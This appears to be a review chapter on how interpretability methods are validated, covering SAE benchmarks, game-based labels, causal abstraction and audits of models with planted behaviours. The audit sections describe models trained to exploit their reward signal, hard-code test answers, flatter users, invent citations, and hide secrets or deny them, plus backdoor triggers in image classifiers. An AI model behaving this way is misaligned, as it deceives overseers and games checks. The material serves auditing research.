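In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave each SAE as many latents as there were features to find. They generated data from 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and used SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active.

When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU (which learns a threshold for each latent) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to identify them. This is a little surprising, because TopK uses exactly 20 active latents for every sample, although the true number varies. Korznikov and colleagues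 suggest that fixing the number leaves less room for alternative solutions, but they did not test this.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as frequent as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

Even at the lower figure, an SAE could describe much of the activity, because the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings in this experiment. But an SAE that found only these common features would be of little use to someone looking for a rare one, and rare features may be the ones that matter for safety.

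The same four designs also went through *SynthSAEBench*, with these results:

| SAE | Explained variance, *k* = 20 | Similarity to true features, *k* = 20 | Explained variance, *k* = 100 | Similarity to true features, *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

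Matryoshka comes last in this table, although it did best in the benchmark's own paper. The two teams used different training settings and different measures of similarity, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also modified Matryoshka's training to reduce the number of latents that never fire. They did not test plain TopK, which did best in this table. Comparing an SAE's latents with known features shows how well that particular SAE did, but not whether its design or its training settings explain the result.

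### Checking the scores that researchers use on real models

Nobody can compute feature recovery on a language model, so researchers use substitute scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used the synthetic features to check three of these scores on 35 trained SAEs and a perfect one built from the true features.

Sparse probing, which selects a few latents and trains a small classifier on them to detect a concept, did best. With 16 latents and concepts that combined several features, its ranking of the SAEs correlated at 0.82 with how well their directions matched the true ones. But the score can't distinguish good SAEs from mediocre ones on concepts as easy as single features. Almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on these, even though the average similarity of their directions to the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

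Spurious correlation removal did much worse. Researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. They then ablate the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. At the usual setting of ten latents, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones, possibly because a perfect SAE keeps the misleading cue in a single latent, so the other nine ablations only do damage. With 500 latents, the score's correlation with true quality was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score lower. The third score, targeted probe perturbation, had essentially no correlation at its usual setting with how well the SAEs matched the true directions.

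### SAEs with random parts

Another way to check a score is to see how well an SAE does when it cannot learn properly. Korznikov and colleagues left Gemma 2 2B intact and trained SAEs on it while holding some of the SAEs' parts at random values. Heap and colleagues had instead randomised the network and trained the SAE normally. The table gives results for BatchTopK. The probing column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses one latent, where guessing would score 0.5. The editing column measures whether swapping latents changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

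| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions must stay near their random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random, fixed directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random, fixed encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that their handicapped baseline SAEs "match" fully trained ones, but they use the best baseline for each score. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every score. Across all the models and layers they tested, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

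The SAE version that stays near its random starting points could still have learned a lot about the features. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their initial values, which permits a direction like 0.8*r* + 0.6*f*, where *r* is the random start and *f* is a true feature at right angles to it. That direction has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in this model.

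The random encoder is the better control for probing because the probe reads coefficients that the encoder computes. It still achieves about 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Among more than 70,000 latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A probing score is hard to interpret without this comparison. This supports the researchers' main conclusion that passing the standard tests doesn't show that an SAE has found real features.

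### Chess and Othello boards as labels

Networks trained on games provide real activations together with some known facts. *Emergent World Representations* (Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced an Othello network that learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Othello has too many possible games to memorise, so a network that predicts well probably keeps track of the board.

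Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 SAEs on this network and as many on a similar one for chess. A program can replay the moves to find the exact position, then label every activation with facts such as "there is a knight on f3". The basic contents of the board can be described by 768 yes-or-no properties in chess (64 squares × 12 kinds of piece) and 128 in Othello.

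They scored the SAEs in two ways. Coverage finds the single latent that best detects each property and averages those latents' F1 scores:

coverage = (1/*n*) Σ max F1(latent, property),

where the sum runs over the *n* properties and the maximum over latents and firing thresholds. Board reconstruction pools the latents. It marks a property as true if any latent that is at least 95% precise for that property is active, then compares the resulting board with the real one.

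| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

(Each figure is the best that any SAE or probe achieved.)

The SAEs picked up something the networks had learned. The gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests they often split a property among several latents. For example, a latent that fires for a knight on f3 only in certain openings might have perfect precision but catch 30% of cases, which gives an F1 of 0.46. A few such latents can together reconstruct the square perfectly.

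SAEs with 8,192 latents did better on the label-based board scores than SAEs with 4,096, although the two sizes scored equally well on the usual measures of sparsity and network performance with the reconstructed activations.

### Atari memory as labels

In Atari games, the labels come from the console's working memory. For *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019), Anand and colleagues identified and checked the bytes that hold important variables, such as object positions, the score and the current room, in 22 games. They trained linear probes to predict each variable from a network's representation of the screen and averaged the probes' F1 scores.

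Raw bytes don't always describe the game on their own, so *OCAtari* processes them into a list of objects, each with a category and a position. It also uses a second method to find the objects in the picture. Comparing the two results can reveal a mislabelled byte.

Researchers could use these labels to score an SAE much as Karvonen and colleagues did with board positions. The coverage metric would need some adjustment, because a ball's position is a number rather than a yes-or-no property, and a network might spread it over many latents that each respond to part of the screen.

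### What the game does not reveal about the network

A game program specifies which variables exist, but not which ones the network represents or uses. The game's memory may hold a value that never affects the picture, and a network whose only input is the screen can't be expected to represent that value. The network may also represent a variable in a different form. Karvonen and colleagues found that latents usually represent pieces as "mine" or "yours" rather than white or black, so they used only the activations just before White's move. If they had used activations from both players' turns, a latent that perfectly detected "my disc on this square" in Othello would score an F1 of only about 0.5 as a detector of black discs, assuming both colours were equally common on that square.

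The labels also don't cover everything a network might represent. Karvonen and colleagues added strategic properties in chess, such as pins, but they chose these from their own knowledge of the game. A latent that matches nothing on the list could be meaningless, or it could detect a pattern that nobody thought to include.

| | Synthetic activations | Networks trained on games |
|---|---|---|
| Where the activity comes from | Random draws with statistics that researchers chose | A trained network |
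| What researchers know | Every feature's direction, and its strength in every sample | The state of the game |
| A known feature or variable has no latent | The SAE missed it | The SAE missed it, or the network represents it differently or not at all |
| A latent matches nothing on the list | The latent is wrong | The latent may be wrong, or the list may be incomplete |

Synthetic data gives clearer results, but they can depend on the statistics chosen for the data. When Chanin varied the synthetic model, the correlation between the spurious correlation removal score and true quality at one setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how they are correlated, so it is not known which version of the synthetic model is closest to one.

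Researchers who test on games don't have to invent the feature statistics, but those statistics are unusual. A chess game begins with 32 pieces on the board, so 32 of the basic properties are true at once. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that features in an Othello network are active far more often than features in language models, which makes the network a harder case for a method that assumes sparsity.

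SAEs did worse than supervised probes in both settings. On the synthetic data, the SAEs scored 0.88 and the probes 0.974, which is a real shortfall because the true features were the target for both methods. The difference in chess coverage is much larger, 0.48 for the SAEs against 0.98 for the probes, but it is harder to interpret. The probes show that the network's activations contain the position of every piece, but the network may not have a separate feature for each piece and square. If it doesn't, an SAE that correctly found the features it does have would get a lower coverage score.

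## Language models with planted behaviours

Researchers can test interpretability methods on full-sized language models if they accept knowing less about the mechanism. They fine-tune an existing model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, until it withholds a piece of information, pursues a hidden objective or has an odd habit. Investigators who haven't seen the training data then study the model, and the researchers score whether a method leads the investigators to the planted behaviour. Unlike the builders of a planted circuit, the researchers haven't chosen which components produce the behaviour.

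Investigators can often find a planted behaviour just by talking to the model. A fair test therefore compares how well the same investigators do with an interpretability tool and with only prompts and outputs. Black-box methods need only prompts and outputs, while white-box methods need the model's activations or weights.

### Triggers planted in image classifiers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, ran an earlier form of this test on image classifiers. They chose 12 features as triggers and, for each one, altered between one in 3,000 and one in 1,500 training images so that the feature would cause a particular wrong answer. Four triggers were patches pasted into a picture, four were visual styles such as wood grain, and four were ordinary objects. After this training, the classifier labelled about 31% of pictures containing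 a fork as cicadas.

The researchers ran 16 attribution methods on pictures that contained a patch and checked whether the heat maps highlighted it. Most did little or no better than an edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

Nine other methods needed no examples of the trigger, because they search for or generate images that push the classifier towards the wrong answer. In a survey of 1,000 people, each person saw the images from one method, or from all nine together, and tried to pick the real trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method got people above 50% overall, and none worked for the visual styles.

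The multiple-choice format made this easier than a real search, where nobody supplies a list of candidates. Casper and colleagues add that planting a behaviour tends to create a strong link between trigger and answer, so real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

### Secrets and hidden objectives

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the system that scores answers during training, then challenged human teams to discover this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. The teams' tools included SAEs, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits inspecting SAE features with revealing the objective. But four teams are too few to measure how much a tool helped, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. *Building and evaluating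 alignment auditing agents* therefore gave the same challenge to an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, and the agent also discovered the objective.

Comparisons can be more controlled when a model's secret is small, such as a single word. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes a model trained to give hints about the word "smile" without ever saying it. Under the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to its intermediate activations, the probability of "smile" peaked around layers 30 to 37.

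In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three sets of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying they had it. Depending on the set, the knowledge was a secret word, the user's gender or an encoded instruction. A smaller language model then guessed the secret from a single exchange, with or without the output of an interpretability tool. On ordinary prompts, the logit lens and SAEs improved its guesses in most settings. Their output from the models before fine-tuning helped little or not at all, so the tools were detecting something fine-tuning had added.

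The tools did less well when the prompt asked for the secret directly. A model can refuse such a request without using the secret, so its activations contain little information about it. A simple black-box technique worked much better, in which the investigators wrote the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This and a similar technique revealed the gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time, but neither worked well for the secret word.

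### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They also trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which makes 56 models.

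An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The three best tools were all black-box and raised the success rate to between 52% and 58%. They used another language model to write many varied prompts, ran them, and gave the agent the results. With the same prompting techniques, only about 35% of runs succeeded when the agent had to write the prompts itself.

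The white-box tools helped on only one of the four types of model:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confessing | Average change with a white-box tool, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, were among the better white-box tools. SAEs and the logit lens helped little overall, but SAEs made a big difference in one case. A model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with SAEs. SAE features related to AI governance had prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. The agent still did better with activation oracles,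 succeeding in 14 runs, and with two of the black-box tools, succeeding in 15 runs with each.

A poor result can come from the agent as well as the tool. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap and think better agents may narrow it. Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best current models, so the benchmark probably understates what an investigator could now do with the same tools.

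Tools can also mislead an agent. Adding a direction associated with honesty to a model's activations reduced the agent's success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often generated confessions to faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads.

### Separating a tool's help from the model's own account

In their tests of models with hidden decision rules, Zhong and colleagues controlled how much an investigator could learn by asking a model about its rule. They trained some models to explain their rule correctly, some to give a false explanation, and some to answer without explaining. An AI agent saw ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool, and predicted the model's answers to new inputs. The table shows the percentage it got right.

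| What the agent had besides the ten examples | No explanation | Correct explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching (a refined form of gradient attribution) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
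| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When a model explained itself correctly, its explanation was more useful than any white-box tool. Otherwise, the two gradient methods did best, scoring about 3 to 5 points higher than the examples alone. They helped the agent identify which fields the rule used. With no explanation available, its F1 score on this was 78% with relevance patching and 62% without a tool. The agent still had to infer the exact thresholds from ten examples, which limited its accuracy.

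Zhong and colleagues also tested a program that listed decision trees consistent with the ten examples and took a majority vote. It used nothing from inside the model, yet it scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5%, close to the scores of the gradient methods. The program had an unfair advantage, since it was built on the assumption that the rule was a decision tree. But its scores show that an investigator who knew what sort of rule to look for could have got much of what relevance patching added from the examples alone.

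Because the researchers had planted the rules, they could also check what each tool was measuring. They calculated how much of the variation in each tool's scores was explained by which field was being scored, the field's value, and whether the rule used the field. For relevance patching, whether the rule used the field explained a further 56% of the variation after the other two factors. For the logit lens, it explained a further 2%, while the identity of the field explained 47%. The logit lens was mostly detecting that the prompt mentioned a field, such as a car's colour, whether or not that field affected the decision.

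They then had a coding agent try 78 variations on the tools over about 25 hours. The agent improved on relevance patching by 1 to 2 points and found no new source of information.

### Traces left by narrow fine-tuning

The main threat to these tests is that planting a behaviour may leave marks that ordinary training would not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such marks in 33 models with planted behaviours. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 pieces of web text that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. For each of the first five token positions *j*, they calculated the average difference in the activations of a middle layer,

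*δ*(*j*) = average of [*h*′(*j*) − *h*(*j*)],

where *h*′ comes from the fine-tuned model and *h* from the original.

They translated these vectors into words, and between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning data. For example, one word from a model trained on false facts about baking cakes was "Culinary". Adding *δ* to a model's activations while it wrote also made the text reflect the subject of the fine-tuning data. When they asked the cake model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began a text about a cake baking method.

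An AI agent given these results and five chances to question the models identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. It identified the purpose in 82% of cases from the results alone, and in 39% when it had 50 questions but no results.

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by acting as though all text is about cakes. To test this, they removed the fine-tuned model's shift along *δ* and left the rest of its activations unchanged:

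*h*″ = *h*′ − *u* [*u* · (*h*′ − *h*)], with *u* = *δ*/‖*δ*‖.

This made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two of the three models also became better at predicting ordinary text, as the overfitting explanation implies. For the third, a Gemma model, replacing activations along almost any direction did some harm, so the result on ordinary text was unclear.

Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace. A tool that finds planted behaviours by comparing a model with its original may therefore be detecting a by-product of planting, in which case its success rate would be weak evidence of how well it finds behaviours that arise in ordinary training.

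Most of the tools in AuditBench and in the tests by Zhong and colleagues examine one model alone, so this finding applies to them less directly, but it does still apply. In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word models without unrelated data, and the logit lens and other white-box tools were "unrealistically effective" on them. The later version used ten times as many unrelated examples as secret-related ones.

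Traces might also explain why, in AuditBench, white-box tools helped only on models trained on documents. Those documents all concerned the planted behaviour, whereas half of the demonstration conversations were ordinary. But the best black-box tools also helped most on the document-trained models, so those behaviours may have been easier to bring out with any kind of tool.

### Whether ordinary data removes the traces

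Minder and colleagues found that the traces became much weaker when they mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, even at one piece for every ten documents about the false facts. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the broad topic. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially one of the Llama models.

Szablewski and colleagues separated these two effects. They planted three harmless quirks in small language models: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder to identify in two, easier in two, and made little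 difference in four. With the logit lens, there was a moderate tendency for traces of the quirk to be weaker when unrelated data was mixed in.

The earlier result may therefore be partly due to weaker behaviour as well as better-hidden traces. The two studies also used different tools and training data, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

The training method mattered more consistently. The activation oracles identified the quirk 41% of the time on average in the fine-tuned models, but only 11% of the time in models that had learned it during a normal stage of chatbot training, for which Szablewski and colleagues had modified some of the original data. The second method is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise by accident. The rate was also low, at 16%, for models that had learned a quirk from another model's answers. Changing the order of the training data made little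 difference, so chance is unlikely to explain these gaps, although the researchers checked this only for the cake quirk.

These numbers suggest that tools often have higher success rates on narrowly fine-tuned models than they would on other models. They don't give a correction factor, because the ranking of training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the original model. A benchmark that uses a single training method could even rank the tools incorrectly.

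### Damage to the rest of the model

Fine-tuning can make interpretability tools look worse as well as better. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the models with hidden decision rules, all trained to answer without an explanation. The models' chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and they scored 47% on a measure of how closely their written reasoning resembled the original's.

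Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The new models kept more of their general ability. The logit lens also tended to improve most at revealing the rule where that ability recovered most. Damage to the original models may therefore partly explain why the logit lens did poorly in the original tests. The evidence is only a correlation, and this damage can't be the full explanation if the logit lens mainly registers which field the prompt mentions.

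A planted behaviour isn't always easier to read in a less damaged model. Wang and colleagues also planted biases about patients' race, gender and age in models that answer medical questions. Models with the race bias tended to reveal more through a method related to the logit lens when their medical accuracy was better (a correlation of 0.49), but models with the gender bias tended to reveal less when their chat quality was better (−0.40). All three white-box tools the researchers tried helped an AI investigator find the race bias, while steering towards honesty made the age bias harder to find.

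Their advice on training data conflicts with that of Minder and colleagues, who recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. In the medical models, adding general chat data made the written reasoning less like the original's in all six comparisons, partly because the models copied the chat data's formatting. These models had almost no readable traces to begin with, so the added data had little to remove. It seems sensible to check a model for traces before deciding whether to mix in unrelated data.

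### More realistic models, weaker answer keys

An SAE feature that leads an investigator to the right guess is a useful hint, but nobody can look up whether the model uses that feature to produce the behaviour. A vague description of the fine-tuning data could get the same score as an accurate account of the mechanism.

Even the behavioural answer key is incomplete, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that Llama already had. An investigator could find a real problem and get no credit because nobody had planted it. In a compiled transformer, by contrast, researchers can check a claim about any component, but the model does nothing that anyone would need to audit.

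Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied unexpected behaviours that language models already had instead of planting new ones. They used an AI agent to find the behaviours, then edited the prompts to see which edits changed the behaviour. Other agents had to predict the results, and those with tools for reading activations did no better than those that only read the transcript. These behaviours can't contain traces of planting, but the answer key is narrower still, because it records only how the output changed after each edit.

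## Whether the known mechanism is the only correct description

The builders of a testbed mark a method wrong when its answer differs from theirs. This can penalize a correct answer, because a system can have several correct descriptions even when its builders know every detail of it.

### A complete specification can leave the purpose open

Anyone can copy every byte of a games cartridge and look up what each instruction does. Suppose one routine subtracts 1 from a byte of memory on every frame and jumps elsewhere when the byte reaches zero. This is a complete description of the routine's mechanism, but it leaves out the routine's purpose. The byte could be a timer, a fuel supply or the delay before an enemy appears, and someone would have to trace what the rest of the program does after the jump to find out which. If the jump both ends a bonus round and releases an enemy, "bonus timer"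 and "enemy delay" are both correct labels. A method scored against only one of them would lose points for giving the other.

Labels for larger parts are also human choices. Engineers group some of the 6502's transistors and wires together and call them an arithmetic logic unit because this helps them explain the chip. Another grouping might help with a different question.

Compiled transformers seem to avoid this problem, since the compiler derived their weights from a known program. But if two programs compile to the same weights, it seems unfair to penalise a method for returning the one the builders didn't use.

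### When a program describes a network

Causal abstraction is a formal theory of when a program correctly describes a network, and it underlies the training method that researchers use to plant circuits. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, give a definition based on a translation *τ*, which turns any state of the network *N* into a state of the program *P*. Every state of the program must be the translation of some network state, and interventions must have matching effects:

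*τ*(*N* after intervention *I*) = *P* after the matching intervention *ω*(*I*).

In the strictest version, each variable in the program has its own separate neurons. A looser version allows variables to be spread over many neurons. Researchers rewrite a layer's activations in new coordinates using a reversible function *φ*, called an alignment map, and then assign each variable its own coordinates. To swap a variable, they apply *φ*, replace that variable's coordinates with those from another input, and apply the inverse of *φ* to recover ordinary activations.

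Researchers can rarely test every possible intervention, so they usually report interchange intervention accuracy on a sample of swaps. A network can satisfy the definition for more than one program.

### Two descriptions of one XOR network

A small network that computes exclusive or (XOR) can show how this happens. The answer should be "yes" when exactly one of the inputs *A* and *B* is 1. The network has two hidden units:

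*h*₁ = relu(*A* + *B*), *h*₂ = relu(*A* + *B* − ½), output = 3*h*₁ − 4*h*₂.

It answers "yes" if the output is above ½.

| Inputs | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1½ | 0 |

Someone could say that *h*₁ detects "at least one" (above ½) and *h*₂ detects "both" (above 1), so the network computes "at least one, but not both". Someone else could set the thresholds differently and say that *h*₁ detects "both" (above 1½) and *h*₂ detects "at least one" (above ¼). Both accounts fit every activation and answer in the table, although they assign the two parts of the formula to opposite units.

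Swaps can distinguish these accounts. If the base input is (0, 0) and *h*₁ comes from the source input (1, 0), the output is 3 and the network answers "yes". The first account predicts this, because "at least one" is now true and "both" is still false. The second predicts "no", because neither detector is on. Across all 32 swaps of a single unit, the first account predicts the answer correctly every time and the second does so 12 times.

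But another description also passes. It treats the two units together as a count of the ones, and the network outputs "yes" when the count is 1. This description covers only swapping both units at once, and after that swap the network gives the correct answer for the source input, as the counting program does. "At least one, but not both" and "count the ones and check for 1" are therefore both valid, although the counting description is less detailed because it doesn't predict what happens when only one unit is swapped.

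### How many descriptions fit a trained network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched it in two ways, matching the two main strategies in interpretability.

The first strategy looks for a circuit and then interprets it. Méloux and colleagues ran every subset of the network by itself and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", consistently with its inputs. They found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 across all the circuits. In another XOR network, they found the ambiguity from the example above, where one neuron could be read as either of two gates, depending on the threshold, and its neighbour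 was then read as the other.

In the second strategy, the researchers started with a candidate algorithm and looked for a place in the network where it fitted. They tried only two algorithms for XOR on the first network. Both fitted with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, in a total of 159 different ways.

Larger networks generally had more descriptions. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. No network had exactly one description under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% did under the second. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of descriptions, but the reduction levelled off after about four gates.

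The larger counts probably exaggerate the problem. Circuits that differ by a single connection are counted separately, and the readings of each circuit only had to be consistent with the network's ordinary activity. The second account of the XOR example also passes that test, but swaps rule it out. The 159 fits are harder to dismiss because they did pass swaps, but those swaps changed only neurons that stood for a variable in the algorithm, and neurons outside the fit could still have affected the answer. Strict IIT closes this loophole for planted circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that full causal abstraction is stricter than the usual accuracy score, because it also requires researchers to account for the parts they leave out.

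Nobody can run such a search on a large model, but the researchers found a similar result in part of a bigger network. They trained it to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few small layers alone. They also found that choosing the simplest description still leaves more than one candidate. They argue that whether this matters depends on the purpose, since an explanation that lets people predict and control a network can be useful without being unique. They compare the situation to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

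### Alignment maps that can fit almost any program

The choice of alignment map can make matters much worse. Sutter and colleagues prove that if *φ* can be any reversible function, any program for a task is a valid abstraction of any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
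- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to hold the program's variables in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

Roughly, each input leaves a distinct pattern in the network, so a complicated enough map can identify the input from its pattern. It can then select a pattern that produces whatever answer the program would give after the swap. Because the map is carrying out the program's computation, a perfect score is no evidence of how the network computes its answers.

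Sutter and colleagues also tested how often this happens when the map is learned from examples, as it has to be in practice. They used Pythia, a family of language models, and the task of working out who receives something in a sentence with two names. The program's one internal variable recorded the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, the program fitted the models almost perfectly before they had been trained. It also fitted the two smallest models fairly well after training, although they never learned the task. The theorem assumes that the network gives the right answers, so these results show that the problem also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

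Restricting *φ* to linear functions made it much easier to tell whether the model had learned the task. In the 410-million-weight model, which began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, the accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's own performance, while a flexible map scored nearly 100% throughout. Testing on sentences with names that had not appeared in training also helped. The flexible map's accuracy was low on these sentences, which suggests that it had memorised facts about particular names.

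Neither restriction fully solves the problem. Some networks appear to store information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps for this task but say they can't formally justify this.

Most planted circuits avoid the problem of multiple correct descriptions because their builders fix in advance which component holds which variable. The problem arises when a testbed allows variables to move, as when Lindner and colleagues' compressed sorting program changed how it stored positions. A fair scoring method would accept the new encoding, but it would need to limit how complicated the translation from the original could be. Without that limit, it would have to accept any description.

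### Running the same analysis on random networks

An alignment map that fits an untrained network perfectly fails an obvious control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* develops this control into a statistical test. Researchers run their method on the trained network and on *B* copies with random weights, then calculate

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1).

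With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a small test can pass the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies the test to probes. A probe for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing on every layer of BERT, but it didn't do significantly better on any layer than on the 100 random copies. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only on the middle layers.

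The network may still contain the information despite a failure here. In a small Pythia model, a linear probe on the word vectors entering the first layer already explained about 45% of the variation in places' latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The random copies kept the trained word vectors, so the comparison isolates what the layers add. Randomising the word vectors too would have tested something different. Other possible controls include randomising a single block of layers, shuffling the labels, or using a partly trained copy.

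Random networks are less useful for choosing between the accounts of the XOR network, because a random network probably wouldn't compute XOR, so neither account would fit it.

### Checking the steps as well as the answer

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes rules for deciding whether an interpretation is valid. The researcher has to write the interpretation as a series of steps and supply two translations, one from the network's activations to the interpretation's symbols and one from the symbols back to activations. Four axioms then limit the error rate.

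| | Compare internal states | Replace part of the network and compare final answers |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | Component equivalence | Component replaceability |
| All steps so far | Prefix equivalence | Prefix replaceability |

The second row is needed because small errors can accumulate. Ten steps that are each wrong 5% of the time could together be wrong up to half the time.

Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a small transformer that solves a logic puzzle called 2-SAT. Each puzzle has ten clauses, such as "*x*₁ or not *x*₂", and the model must determine whether some assignment of true and false to five variables satisfies them all, which it did correctly 99.76% of the time. They concluded that its first block reads the clauses and its second effectively tries the 32 possible assignments, using 34 neurons that each respond to several assignments.

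They interpreted those neurons in two ways. In the simpler interpretation, a neuron switches on if any assignment on its list satisfies the puzzle. The other uses decision trees, which also allow an assignment to switch a neuron off.

| Reading of the neurons | Puzzles with a wrong internal state | Puzzles with a changed final answer after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Simple lists | 31% | 0.3% |
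| Decision trees | 18% | 1.3% |

(The percentages are upper ends of confidence intervals. An internal state is wrong if the reading mispredicts any of the 34 neurons.)

Although the decision trees describe what happens inside the model more accurately, the simple reading better preserves the model's answers, so a scoring scheme based only on the answers would rank the simple reading higher.

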